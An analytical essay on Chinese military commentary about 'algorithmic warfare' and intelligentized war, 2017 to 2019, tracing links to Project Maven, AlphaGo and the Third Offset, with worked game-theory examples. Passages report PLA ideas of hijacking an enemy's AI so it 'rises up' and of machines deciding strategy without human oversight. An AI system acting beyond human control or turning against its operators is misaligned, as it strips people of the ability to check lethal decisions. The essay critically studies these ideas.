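# "Algorithmic warfare" (算法战) in Chinese military commentary, 2017 to 2019

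## Project Maven, AlphaGo and the Chinese idea of intelligentized war

From 2017 on, Chinese military writers used the term "algorithmic warfare" (算法战) for a future kind of war that the side with the better algorithms would win. An algorithm is a set of rules that a computer follows to solve a problem. These writers mainly meant machine learning algorithms, in which software works out its own rules from large amounts of data. Most of the writers were officers or scholars of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. The English phrase came from the US Department of Defense, which in April 2017 gave it to a small new team, the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, or Project Maven. The Chinese writers applied the phrase to whole wars, while the American team wanted a computer to help it look through drone video.

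Three Chinese names come up repeatedly. PLA Daily (解放军报) is the PLA's official newspaper and also prints signed articles by officers and military scholars. The National Defense University educates the PLA's officers. The Academy of Military Science drafts strategy and doctrine and answers to the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces. A signed article by someone at one of these institutions gives only that person's view. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a long study of Chinese military writing on AI, Elsa Kania found no formal PLA strategy for AI and no agreed theory of its use in war.

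### What the Pentagon set up in April 2017

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created the team in a short memorandum of 26 April 2017, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team's broad purpose was to turn the department's "enormous volume of data" into usable intelligence quickly. Its narrower first task was to automate part of the analysis of video from American drones filming the campaign against Islamic State. Work wanted software that would detect objects in the video, classify them and alert an analyst. The team had to label footage to train the algorithms, find the computing power, and then fit the results into existing programmes in sprints of 90 days. The memorandum uses the phrase "algorithmic warfare" only in the team's name and does not define it.

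Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the team's director, described the problem in Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017). Analysts spent 80 percent of their time on the mundane work of watching video, and typed what they saw into spreadsheets by hand. About 60 percent of the footage showed nothing of interest because the drone was still flying to or from the area it was sent to film. The team had no budget line of its own, so Congress had to approve a transfer of $70 million. Shanahan wanted troops to have working algorithms before the end of 2017, a very short schedule by Pentagon standards.

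Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team's work, gave details that summer in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The software would look for 38 classes of objects. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or perhaps three, and said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

The team began with six people, none of them an AI expert, Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. People labeled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets. The team met its deadline, and the first algorithms reached analysts in early December. One early trial used video from a ScanEagle, a small drone, in the Middle East. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), the software correctly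 identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time at first, and about 80 percent after little more than a week of updates.

The project was fairly modest, and deliberately so, despite the word "warfare" in its name. In April, Breaking Defense (2017) had already assured readers that it was "not SkyNet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Allen writes that outside experts had advised the department to begin with a problem that had plenty of data, put no lives at stake and could tolerate occasional failure.

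Still, foreign readers had some reason to think the project was about more than drone video. Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2017), in *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic-Warfare Team*, called the first assignment "a relatively modest one" but pointed out that labels on people in a video can feed into a judgment about whom soldiers may lawfully attack. The project's officials also made claims that went beyond its first assignment. Shanahan spoke of showing early wins and then starting to "open Pandora's box", and listed targeting and command and control among the later uses. Cukor said "We are in an AI arms race", though the race he went on to describe was mostly between internet companies.

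### From informatized to intelligentized war

Chinese authors fitted news of this kind into existing PLA theory, which sorts modern war into stages by the technology that matters most. Mechanized war relies on engines in tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatized war (信息化战争) relies on information technology: sensors, networks, and precision weapons that depend on both. Intelligentized war (智能化战争) is the stage that PLA writers expect next, in which AI will matter as much as information technology does now. Translators keep the awkward English terms because the Chinese ones share the suffix 化, roughly "-ize", which shows that they form a series.

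The stages overlap. After the United States showed what precision weapons and networks could do in the 1991 Gulf War, the PLA spent the following decades trying to catch up. *Chinese Perceptions of the “Third Offset Strategy”* (Wood 2016) noted that the PLA aimed to complete both mechanization and informatization by 2020, so PLA authors were theorizing about the third stage while their own forces were still working through the first two. Kania attributes some of their eagerness to the PLA's late start in the information revolution and its fear of another "generational gap" with the US military.

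Commentators drew the line between the stages in different places. Major General Wang Kebin, a former head of the PLA's informatization department, wrote in 2015 of a single information revolution that went from digitalization through networking to intelligentization. On that view, AI completes informatized war rather than replacing it. The practical reasoning is that once an army has filled the battlefield with sensors, its staff can no longer read all the data and need machines to do it. The official position stayed cautious. China's 2019 defence white paper, quoted in English by War on the Rocks, describes intelligent warfare only as "on the horizon".

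Much of the Chinese argument about AI concerns speed and draws on an American idea, the OODA loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a repeating cycle in which each side observes, orients itself (makes sense of what it has observed), decides and acts. The side that completes the cycle faster has the advantage. If one headquarters needs ten minutes for a full cycle and its opponent needs four, the faster side will have acted twice before the slower side acts on what it first saw. The slower side's plan then fits a situation that no longer exists, so having somewhat better information doesn't help it much.

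Kania found that PLA writers referred often to Boyd's OODA loop and expected AI to shorten it dramatically. One Chinese defence-industry expert argued in 2017 that war had already entered an age of "OODA 2.0", in which machines gathered and analysed information, and that AI would bring a version 3.0. PLA researchers also studied Deep Green, a project run in the 2000s by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its designers wanted software that would keep a commander ahead of the enemy by generating options and predicting how each would turn out.

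Maven belongs to the early stages of the loop. Software that finds a truck in a video helps an analyst to observe, and perhaps to orient, but not to decide. Deep Green was about deciding, and so was AlphaGo's victory, the event that made the deepest impression on Chinese military authors in these years.

### A board game and an American strategy

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) describes how it worked. One set of neural networks evaluated positions and another chose the moves. DeepMind trained them on human experts' games and then had the program play against itself. The program came up with tactics that no human player had anticipated.

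The PLA reacted quickly to AlphaGo's victory at Go, an ancient Chinese game. In April 2016 the journal *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop where researchers from the Academy of Military Science, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology discussed what the match meant for military command. In August the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission wrote in the Party journal *Seeking Truth* that AlphaGo's victory demonstrated AI's "tremendous potential" in operational command, planning and decision support. This article is better evidence of the PLA's official view than any workshop, because a department of the high command published it under its own name.

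Kania concluded that PLA thinking on AI had been "influenced not by a war but by a game". The workshops are a matter of record, and Kania plausibly inferred from them that the match had caught the PLA's imagination "at the highest levels". The PLA has very little recent combat experience and relies heavily on simulations and war games to train commanders and test ideas, so a machine that masters a strategy game is of obvious interest to it. Major General Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University was working on an artificial opponent for the PLA's computerized war games. In September 2017 a Chinese program, CASIA-Prophet 1.0, beat teams of human players by 7 to 1 in a war-gaming final at the university.

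Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao wrote in PLA Daily in June 2017 that "Go and warfare are quite similar", with the board as the battlefield and the player as the commander. But in Go, both players see the entire board, they take turns, and the rules never change. A Go program can also learn by playing itself as often as its makers like, but nobody can repeat a war to train a program. Some Chinese researchers saw at least part of this difficulty. Kania reports their complaint that data from real operations is scarce, and data about a likely enemy scarcer still. In September 2017, Li Renbo and Huang Jin called for "cool thinking" about the AI craze.

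The other influence was the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy. An offset strategy uses technology to make up for an enemy's advantage. The United States relied on nuclear weapons for this early in the Cold War, and later on precision weapons and stealth. In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then secretary of defense, announced what became the Third Offset, and Robert Work was its chief advocate. In Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), Work explained it as a bet that AI and autonomous systems would lead to "a new era of human-machine collaboration and combat teaming".

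Chinese analysts closely followed the US third offset strategy. Wood found regular coverage in PLA Daily and other Chinese publications, under the names 第三次抵消战略 and 第三个对消战略, both meaning "third offset strategy". In *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* (2017), Fan Gaoyue, a retired senior colonel who had worked at the Academy of Military Science, counted hundreds of Chinese papers on the subject since 2014 and sorted them by their explanation of Washington's motives. Some analysts saw a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race, some a hoax to cover American weakness, and some a sincere attempt to stay ahead in technology. Fan attributed the strategy to American anxiety about relative decline and thought China would probably develop the weapons it most needed rather than match the United States item by item.

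Not every Chinese paper on the Third Offset focused on AI. Fan's summary of the strategy's technologies covers space, undersea systems, air power, missile defence and "new concept" weapons, and its closest reference to AI is a mention of automated unmanned systems and smart weapons in the last group. Wood cites three researchers at a Chinese aerospace institute who saw precision weapons and electronic warfare as the core of the strategy. Pang Hongliang of the National Defense University, by contrast, made AI central. Pang's article in PLA Daily of 28 January 2016 announced the dawn of an "intelligentization military revolution" before AlphaGo had played Lee Sedol. According to Kania, Pang had published a book on intelligentized war as early as the 2000s.

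### How much Maven can explain

The dates rule out a simple account in which the Pentagon invented algorithmic warfare and Chinese officers copied it. Pang's article appeared fifteen months before Work signed the memorandum, and the AlphaGo workshop took place a year before the signing. In January 2017 PLA Daily published "Artificial Intelligence Opens the Door to Intelligentized Warfare" by Zhu Qichao and two colleagues, and that same month Yuan Yi of the Academy of Military Science asked in print whether AI would command future wars. The "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for human thought, had been described in print by March 2016.

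Kania's two accounts from 2017 fit this. The June essay does not mention Maven. The November report discusses it as an American programme, but the chapter on how the PLA came to its ideas is about AlphaGo, the Third Offset and Deep Green. These omissions are weak evidence, because Chinese authors had little time to write about Maven before either account appeared. The memorandum was less than six weeks old in June, and Maven had not yet fielded an algorithm in November.

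Maven and the Third Offset are also hard to treat as separate causes. Work was behind both, and a second Breaking Defense (2017) article, from May, told readers who wanted to see the Third Offset in practice to watch the new algorithmic warfare team. Chinese analysts who had been reading about the strategy since 2014 would naturally have seen Maven as its latest instalment, and Maven's importance to them would have had little to do with drone video.

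A rise in Chinese writing on military AI after April 2017 is also weak evidence, by itself, of Maven's influence. That July, the Chinese government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which named command decision-making and defence equipment among the intended uses. A Hoover Institution paper traces Beijing's support for AI partly to worry about Western superiority after AlphaGo. PLA authors would have had good reason to write about AI that year even without Maven. Similar subject matter is weak evidence too, since the PLA had its own glut of sensor data and its own reasons for wanting machines to sort it.

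The strongest case for Maven's influence is the vocabulary. 算法 means "algorithm", literally "method of calculation", and 战 means "war" or "battle", so 算法战 closely matches the Pentagon's "algorithmic warfare". This is not quite conclusive, since Lewis and colleagues had proposed the term "war algorithm" in the autumn of 2016. But a military newspaper was much more likely to notice an official team with funding, a general and a deadline than a legal concept from Harvard. Maven also gave Chinese authors a real programme to cite, when previously they had only AlphaGo and some speeches.

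The other Chinese term, 算法博弈 ("algorithm game"), has no counterpart in Work's memorandum. Li Minghai used it in 2019 for a contest that two advanced militaries fight through their algorithms. 博弈 is the ordinary Chinese word for a strategic contest and for the "game" of game theory. Its second character, 弈, is an old word for playing Go.

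## War at machine speed in Chinese military writing, 2017 and 2018

In 2017 and 2018 Chinese military writers argued that machines would have to make more of the decisions in war because people would be too slow. This argument is easier to find in their work than the label 算法战. None of the 335 endnotes in Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* cites a Chinese article about 算法战, or about the Pentagon team under its Chinese name (算法战跨职能小组). Kania mentions Project Maven mainly as a contrast, because the Pentagon had chosen a narrow task of immediate use while the PLA seemed to want AI throughout its forces.

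The closest match to algorithmic warfare is in a 2018 article by Li Fenglei and colleagues at a Chinese aerospace corporation that works on cruise missiles. Masafumi Iida of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies summarizes it in a survey, 飯田 (2020), *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (roughly, "The Military Impact of AI as Seen from the People's Liberation Army"). Li and colleagues expected machines to do the front-line fighting, with every platform on one network, and the side with the better algorithms to win, which they called 算法致胜, "victory by algorithm". The idea is very nearly the same as algorithmic warfare, but it comes from defence engineers in a technical journal, not from officers in PLA Daily.

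Neither Kania nor Iida set out to trace the term 算法战, and PLA Daily printed more on AI than either of them cites, so the term may well have appeared there. Still, the vocabulary of 2017 and 2018 is weaker evidence of Maven's influence than the close match between the English and Chinese phrases suggests.

The usual term in PLA Daily was "intelligentized war". On 26 July 2018, Li Shijiang and two co-authors defined it as war that relies mainly on AI and argued that it was bound to come, just as new forms of war had followed gunpowder and the steam engine. Two weeks later, He Lei, a general and former vice president of the Academy of Military Science, published "Intelligentized War Is Not Far Off" in the same paper. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry Academy had made a more modest claim in March, calling intelligentized war the highest form of informatized war.

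The subject was also gaining acceptance outside the military press. In October 2018, the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, put AI and the changing form of war on its agenda for the first time, as the journalist Yang Tiehu reported in 杨 (2018), *专家:人工智能造就全新作战模式 要准确把握趋势*. Xi Jinping's high-profile speeches on AI, recounted in China Brief's *A Smarter Battlefield?*, gave officers and editors another reason to take up the subject.

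### How far to trust Kania's account

Most of what English readers know about the arguments of 2017 comes from Kania. She worked from open Chinese sources, including newspapers, government plans, academic and technical articles, and patents, and she also talked to PLA academics. She called her report initial and its analysis "necessarily somewhat speculative". Secret research doesn't appear in open sources, and a newspaper's praise for a new system doesn't show how well it works.

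Kania often writes that "the PLA" expects or intends something, but she cautions in a footnote that its leaders may not agree with one another and that technical officers and commanders probably differ. Many of her sources are individual scholars. Her report is good evidence that these ideas were circulating and that the high command took an interest in them, but much weaker evidence of what the PLA would do. She often hedges her own forecasts with "could" and "likely".

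### Too much data and too little time

The argument for war at machine speed starts from the problem of too much data. In PLA Daily in February 2017, Chen Yufei and Xia Wenjun called processing sensor data a "bottleneck" for commanders. They expected deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, to analyse satellite images far faster than people could. Ten weeks after their article appeared, the Pentagon set up the Maven team, whose software was meant to do a similar job.

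Some officers hoped for much more than faster reading. In March 2017 Lieutenant General Li Qiaoming, who commanded the ground forces of the Northern Theater Command, wrote that big data and cloud computing could make command more "scientific" and the battlefield more transparent. Li wanted to overcome the "fog of war", a commander's uncertainty about what is happening.

Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao were more doubtful in their PLA Daily article that June. They thought the fog of war and the unpredictability of human behaviour would continue to limit how much a machine could help a commander. They had a point, since software that sorts reports quickly can't supply what the sensors missed, and an enemy who knows what the software is designed to detect can feed it decoys. According to Iida, PLA Daily writers returned to this in 2019, warning that false information could mislead an algorithm and that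 one built on fixed assumptions would perform badly in unexpected situations.

If the machine reads the data well, though, the slowest part of the OODA loop shifts from observation to the hour in which the staff compares options and the commander picks one. The next step is therefore to have software recommend what to do. Despite their doubts, Chen and Zhou expected rapid recommendations to shorten the command cycle and make up for some of a commander's physical and psychological weaknesses.

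Only the faster side gains from this, so the process has no obvious stopping point. Each army has to act faster than the other, and the time people take to decide soon becomes the largest delay left in the system. In March 2016, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College had already described the end point of this competition as a battlefield "singularity" (奇点), beyond which human thought is too slow for combat. Chen expected intelligent machines to become the main fighters, while people stayed on as planners, administrators and commanders.

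This is an argument about incentives, and it is strongest where the fighting is a race between sensors and weapons. Kania points out that air defence and shipborne missile defence already relied on a high degree of automation, because an incoming missile leaves very little time to respond. The argument is much weaker for a decision such as whether to open a second front. A general who takes a day to decide may lose nothing if the troops need a week to move.

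### In the loop and on the loop

PLA authors described the change in the commander's role with two terms that American writers also used. A human in the loop (人在回路中) approves each decision before the machine acts. A human on the loop (人在回路上) lets the machine act but watches and can step in. Engineers at the National University of Defense Technology had already discussed the distinction in a 2010 article on drone control, and in 2016 the university applied for a patent on a system that would let one operator control several drones.

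Speed pushes people from one role to the other because software can propose strikes faster than a person can check them. An officer who needs thirty seconds to check a proposed strike can approve 120 an hour. If the software proposes a thousand an hour, the officer can let 880 targets go, approve them without checking them, or move onto the loop and interrupt only when something seems wrong.

But the singularity, if it came, would be a problem for the officer on the loop too, because someone who can't follow the fighting fast enough to approve a strike will probably not notice a bad one in time to stop it. Control would then depend mostly on limits that people set beforehand, such as an area the weapons may not leave or a kind of target they may not attack. Kania asks whether even a person in the loop, who approves a target, has really made the decision if machine learning produced nearly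 all the intelligence behind it.

Kania thought the PLA might be less averse than the US military to taking people out of the loop altogether, because PLA authors discussed the possibility openly and wrote little about the law or ethics of autonomous weapons. Robert Work, the official who had set up Maven, predicted that authoritarian regimes would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they saw people as the weak part of the machine.

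The PLA's habits of command can support either forecast. Its senior officers are reluctant to delegate, and sometimes practise "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥), bypassing intermediate commanders to direct small units themselves. Generals who distrust their subordinates might prefer a machine, or they might refuse to give it authority that they won't give to a colonel. The Party has its own reasons to be careful. In the summer of 2017 the internet company Tencent took down two chatbots after they made rude remarks about the Communist Party. Kania left the question open, but thought an early move to full autonomy unlikely.

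In April 2019, Yuan Yi of the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two co-authors gave a more practical answer in a PLA Daily article, which Iida summarizes. They divided command into three levels. Machines would have authority over fast tactical actions such as missile and network defence, except where an action was politically sensitive or the setting unusually complex. At the campaign level, machines would take over part of the planning. People would keep the decisions to start or end a war and the control of weapons of mass destruction. The three authors thus accepted the argument from speed only for decisions where minutes matter.

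### Advice for commanders

The most senior advocate of military AI in Kania's report is Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission. In March 2017, as a delegate to China's legislature, Liu predicted that AI would change how the PLA organized its units, what equipment it used and how it fought. Liu said the PLA had to seize the chance to overtake: "Whoever doesn’t disrupt will be disrupted!"

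Liu's word for overtaking was 弯道超车, to pass another car on a bend. An army that is behind in an established technology has to follow the leader. When the technology changes, the leader's experience and stock of older equipment count for less, and the follower has a chance to get ahead. Liu made these remarks seven weeks before Work signed the Maven memorandum, so they cannot have been a response to it. The general described a hybrid of human and machine intelligence as the highest form that intelligence would take, and was not asking for war without people.

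PLA researchers looked to Deep Green as a model for AI that advises commanders. Deep Green was DARPA's earlier attempt at software that predicts how a commander's options would turn out. Hu Xiaofeng, a war-gaming specialist, analysed the project at length in a lecture in July 2016 and co-wrote a paper that December on making the PLA's command systems more intelligent. An academic at the National Defense University confirmed the interest in Deep Green to Kania in person.

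Kania inferred that the PLA could build something comparable "within the foreseeable future". Her best evidence is the work of Liu Zhong, an engineer at the National University of Defense Technology whose team had been trying to automate parts of the PLA's command systems since 2006. The team had reportedly finished a new system by the end of 2015, and some units had received it, at least for trials. Chinese state media praised it as an "external brain" for commanders. The accounts come from articles celebrating Liu Zhong as a model scientist and give hardly any detail about what the software did. They show that the PLA was trying to build such tools well before Maven, but not that the tools could plan a battle.

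Some PLA authors wanted to temper the enthusiasm. In September 2017, Li Renbo and Huang Jin called for "cool thinking", warning that AI was not "all powerful" and that the PLA should choose its uses according to its operational needs. Chen and Zhou still thought the "art of command" required creativity and could not be automated, at least for the time being. These arguments concerned pace and limits, and Iida found no PLA author who expected AI to matter little, though an official military newspaper might not have printed such a view.

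### What a 7 to 1 win means

In 2018, He Lei said that China's greatest military weakness compared with the United States was that it had never fought a real war (Barno and Bensahel, 2018, *War in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*). PLA exercises also tended to be scripted. Writing in PLA Daily in June 2017, Hu Xiaobo proposed using AI to make training harder and more complex. AlphaGo's unexpected moves were part of AI's appeal, since officers learn little from a predictable opponent.

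CASIA-Prophet 1.0 looked like a step in that direction when it beat leading human teams 7 to 1 in September 2017. If the score counts eight separate games, the program was very probably better than those teams at that game, because a player has only about a 3.5 percent chance of winning seven or more out of eight against an equal opponent.

This does not show that the program was better at war. The designers of a war game decide in advance how far each unit can see, how fast it moves and how likely it is to hit its target. A program can play the game thousands of times and learn which tactics win under those rules. If the designers have underrated the effect of jamming, or overrated how long exhausted troops will hold a position, the program will learn to exploit the mistake and win more games. The score can't reveal the error because it is calculated from the same rules. A real enemy can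 also do things the designers never thought of.

The civilian scholars Jia Zifang and Wang Dong later described the same limit in more general terms in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (贾 and 王, 2020). They called the AI of the time a tool that processed data according to explicit rules. They agreed that it would speed up Boyd's loop, but concluded that it was leading to a more effective kind of informatized war, with intelligent individual units, and did not treat this as a wholly new form of war.

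The usual remedy would be to correct the game with data from real operations, but Chen and Zhou noted that complete data were hard to assemble even on one's own forces. A program can produce more data by playing against itself, but those data describe the game rather than real operations. Within those limits, a strong program can still exploit careless planning, test many variations of an attack in an afternoon and give officers practice against an opponent that doesn't tire.

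### Turning the enemy's machines against it

An army that depends on algorithms gives its enemy something new to attack. PLA writers Zhu Qichao and two colleagues discussed countermeasures to an enemy's military AI in January 2017, as did Chen and Xia a month later. Kania found that the options in these articles included physical destruction and attacks with electromagnetic or microwave weapons. The most ambitious option was to make the enemy lose control of its AI and to alter the AI's procedures, so that the machines staged an "uprising" in one's own favour.

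Such an uprising is best read as an ambition, since Kania's summary gives no method for bringing it about. But corrupting an algorithm is a more serious possibility than the dramatic word suggests. Unlike a destroyed radar, which is obviously out of action, software that someone has tampered with may keep producing answers with no sign that anything is wrong. Kania adds that the users of a "black box", a system whose workings they can't inspect, would have trouble detecting the interference.

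The idea also weakens the case for ever greater speed. The faster a system acts, and the fewer of its decisions a person checks, the more harm a corrupted algorithm can do before anyone notices. An army that expects its enemy to attack its software therefore has a reason to keep some human checks, even if they slow it down. The two ideas appeared in the same articles, but Kania does not report that any PLA author of 2017 weighed one against the other.

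In a November 2018 PLA Daily article that Iida cites, Qiu Hao and Liang Kui raised a different danger. If machines did most of the fighting, fewer soldiers would die, and political leaders might therefore find it easier to decide to go to war.

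## Li Minghai's "algorithm game" and the control of war, 2019

Two months after Qiu and Liang's warning, PLA Daily printed a much more hopeful account of the same future by Li Minghai, a senior colonel who taught at the National Defense University. In this article and a second a few weeks later, Li argued that advanced militaries would fight an "algorithm game" (算法博弈), and that the side with the better algorithms could all but win before the fighting began.

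Secondary accounts disagree about the date of the first article and about Li's job. The Washington Times (2019) dates the article to 19 January. *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (Howard Wang and John Dotson, 2019) cites a copy that the state news agency Xinhua put online on 15 January, so the later date can't be right. The second article came out in issue 2 of *Qianxian* (前线), a Party journal in Beijing, and a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences website republished it on 22 February.

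Li's byline in February 2018 gave the title of deputy director of the university's training centre for war and crisis response, and Wang and Dotson give nearly the same title. CCAS's *CHINA-PLA*, an Indian research centre's summary of their article, instead lists Li as director of an institute. Both accounts also list Li as deputy secretary of the university's Party committee, which would be a surprisingly high post for a senior colonel. Wang and Dotson may have confused two people, because one of the two pages they cite for Li's posts and rank is about the opening of a school of cyberspace security.

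### What Li expected to change

Both articles concern the 制胜机理 of war, usually translated as its "winning mechanism", meaning what makes one side beat the other. In the *Qianxian* article, which Iida summarizes, Li argued that people in each age fight in the same way they produce goods. Craftsmen made swords and spears, factories made tanks and aircraft, and the information industry brought informatized war. Intelligentized war follows once AI takes over calculation from the human brain. This scheme doesn't explain why algorithms, rather than, say, the number of drones a country can build, should decide such a war.

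PLA theorists describe informatized war as "system confrontation" (体系对抗), in which each side tries to break up the other's network of sensors, headquarters and weapons. Li expected the algorithm game to replace this, with machines doing most of the fighting and the side with better algorithms gaining superiority in war. Li presumably had in mind two armies with comparable networks, where the advantage goes to the one whose software uses its network better.

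Li argues that a commander with better algorithms could predict quickly and accurately how a battle would develop, find the best way to fight it, and so achieve what the Washington Times translates as "prevailing before battle starts". The algorithms would also clear away the fog of war, by which Li means the kind that arises "because data cannot be processed in a timely way". Faster processing would help with that, but it would help much less with an enemy commander who hasn't yet decided what to do, because there would be no decision for sensors to detect.

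Li hoped that quantum computing would speed this up exponentially and produce new plans as fast as the enemy changed theirs. Quantum computers are expected to achieve such speedups on some problems, including breaking certain codes, but nobody has shown that battle planning is one of them.

The articles also go further than most PLA writing of the time in handing decisions to machines. Iida reports three forms of what Li called "intelligent decision". In the hybrid form, people make the high-level decisions that call for creativity and machines do the heavy calculation. In the second, a "cloud brain" would link scattered units, serve as their command centre, and re-form its network after a cyberattack. The third, "neural network decision", would need no people. Li thought that if the technology advanced far enough, AI would improve itself and become able to make strategic decisions.

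Other PLA authors did not go that far. That April, Yuan Yi and two co-authors reserved decisions to start or end a war for humans. Later that month, Wang Ronghui of the Army's armoured forces academy argued in PLA Daily that people would continue to design and command wars because machines could not match their creativity or ability to improvise.

The Washington Times said Li's article showed how the PLA "plans to deploy" AI. The sentences it quotes are mostly predictions about whichever force has the better algorithms, and some are fairly far-fetched. Li wrote that large swarms of robots might release more power than a nuclear weapon. His article also describes a beetle-sized drone that scans a soldier's face and strikes the head, which closely resembles the fictional weapon in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film by campaigners against autonomous weapons. This reads like a scholar collecting striking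 examples, and it is poor evidence of a procurement plan.

### An American rival and a borrowed term

The United States strongly influenced Li's interest in the subject. In February 2018 the news site Huanqiu published Li's *用智能化应对网络空间战* (roughly, "Using Intelligentization to Respond to Cyberspace Warfare"). Li complained that Washington posed as a victim of cyberattacks while having the strongest cyber forces in the world, and called the US military the front-runner in intelligentized war. Li wrote that the Third Offset strategy would build AI into the Pentagon's battle networks and let the United States write the rules for winning the next war. Li therefore argued that the PLA had to "overtake on the bend", a phrase Liu Guozhi had used a year earlier, or risk a generational gap in technology.

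In the Huanqiu article, a year before the "algorithm game," Li already saw the United States as the rival, worried about falling behind, and thought that the leader in AI decides how wars are won. But the article never uses the word 算法 (algorithm) or mentions Project Maven. It is good evidence that American strategy shaped Li's thinking, but it provides no evidence that Li got the term from the Pentagon's algorithmic warfare team.

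The term also had a source in game theory. Wang and Dotson point out that 算法博弈 forms the core of 算法博弈论, the Chinese name for algorithmic game theory. Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, and its algorithmic branch studies how computers can find good ones. Their Chinese example is An Bo, a professor who discussed using AI and algorithmic game theory to guard infrastructure against terrorists, patrol borders and counter online rumours. They cite a web page of 20 April 2017, six days before Robert Work signed the Maven memorandum. CCAS places An at "Nanyang Engineering University", but the translation of Wang and Dotson's article gives the Chinese name as 南洋理工大學, which is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. It is unknown whether Li had read An.

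A small patrol problem illustrates the technical term. Suppose one patrol has to protect two sites, the first worth 3 to the defender and the second worth 1. An attacker who strikes an unguarded site takes its value, and one who strikes the guarded site gets nothing. If the patrol always guards the first site, an attacker who notices will hit the second, and the defender is certain to lose 1.

The defender does better by choosing at random. If p is the probability of guarding the first site, the expected loss is 3(1 − p) from an attack there and p from an attack on the second site. Raising p lowers the first loss and raises the second, so the worst case is smallest when the two are equal. Setting 3(1 − p) = p gives p = 3/4, and the expected loss is 3/4 wherever the attacker strikes.

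The defender achieves this without predicting anything. The attacker can watch for a year, work out the probability exactly, and still gain no more than 3/4 on average, as long as nobody can tell on a given day where the patrol will go. A more powerful computer wouldn't help the attacker either. Real patrols have many sites and routes, so finding the right probabilities can take a lot of computing, and better algorithms help with that. But they protect a defender who can't foresee the attack, which is nearly the opposite of Li's promise that the winning commander will foresee it.

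### Why a war is not a patrol

The guarantee of 3/4 also depends on the defender knowing what each site is worth. Suppose the second site is worth 2, because it has a radar whose importance the defender has missed. If the defender still guards the first site three-quarters of the time and the attacker strikes the second, the expected loss is 2 × 3/4, or 1.5. With the correct values, the defender would have guarded the first site with probability 3/5 and held the expected loss to 1.2. In war, each side has to guess what the other values, and those values change. For example, a bridge may be worthless once the army has crossed it.

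The rules may be wrong too. If the patrol stops only half of the attacks on the site it guards, the expected loss at the first site under the old plan is 1.875, two and a half times the figure calculated under the original rules. The best plan is then to guard the first site all the time, which reduces the expected loss to 1.5. Jamming, bad weather or an exhausted crew can change the odds in this way without anyone updating the software.

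The game may also leave out moves that an enemy could make. If an attacker can strike both sites at once, one of them will always be unguarded, and the old plan loses 1.5 on average. Game theorists can allow for all of these complications if they can list the possibilities and give them reasonable probabilities, but an enemy's best move may well be missing from the list.

The patrol example also differs from war in that the defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and this difference matters more for escalation. In a war between two nuclear powers, both can lose almost everything, so they share an interest in stopping before that point. An algorithm that treats their war as zero-sum will not account for that interest.

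### What two foreign readings added

Brent Eastwood, a lecturer at George Washington University and former infantry officer, introduced Li's idea to English readers in February 2019 in China Brief, the Jamestown Foundation's journal on China. He treated it as part of "intelligent operations" (智能化作战), which Xinhua had explained the year before as operations with AI at their core. He thought Li was building on the work of two other Chinese researchers, Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning, who had described a "cognitive confrontation" in which each side attacks the other's understanding of the battle. Eastwood saw the algorithm game as an attempt to reduce the fog of war.

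Eastwood acknowledged that little of this existed. Li gave no concrete steps for building the cloud brain, which might be "many decades away". Yet Eastwood concluded that Chinese theorists were "creating an underlying strategic doctrine" for AI. A few articles are weak support for that conclusion. A military doctrine sets out how an army should organize, train and fight, and by Eastwood's own account, Li's articles did not yet do this.

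Wang and Dotson, writing that April, were more careful. They thought the algorithm game seemed to be the beginning of a doctrinal framework, but they knew of no formal PLA doctrine that included such ideas and cautioned readers not to take them as official thinking. The post Li held and the standing of the publishers persuaded them that the ideas were circulating among the people who work on doctrine. This inference is reasonable but modest, since PLA Daily prints authors who disagree with one another.

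Their main contribution was to connect Li with "war control", the body of Chinese theory about managing how a conflict starts, spreads, escalates and ends. The theory is much older than the algorithm game. Thomas (2020), in *The Chinese Way of War*, cites a 2001 article in *China Military Science* that divided the state's task into preparing for and preventing war in peacetime, and limiting its expansion and escalation in wartime.

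Wang and Dotson drew mainly on the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative book by the Academy of Military Science. Under the book's four limits, a war must not escalate so far that it threatens the survival of the state, set off crises at home and abroad at the same time, do fundamental damage to the economy, or keep the country from reaching its strategic development goals. Within those limits, they argued, PLA theorists seem willing to accept considerable risk and to regard carefully measured escalation as a useful tool.

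That requires very precise control of the enemy as well as one's own troops. PLA authors wanted to move from one-sided to two-sided control, in which a commander also restricts what the enemy can do by attacking its weapons and information systems. Wang and Dotson thought this was beyond human ability, because the commander would also have to know the enemy's intentions and reactions. Li's algorithms, which predict the battle and adjust to it immediately, seemed to them to provide the ability that human commanders lack.

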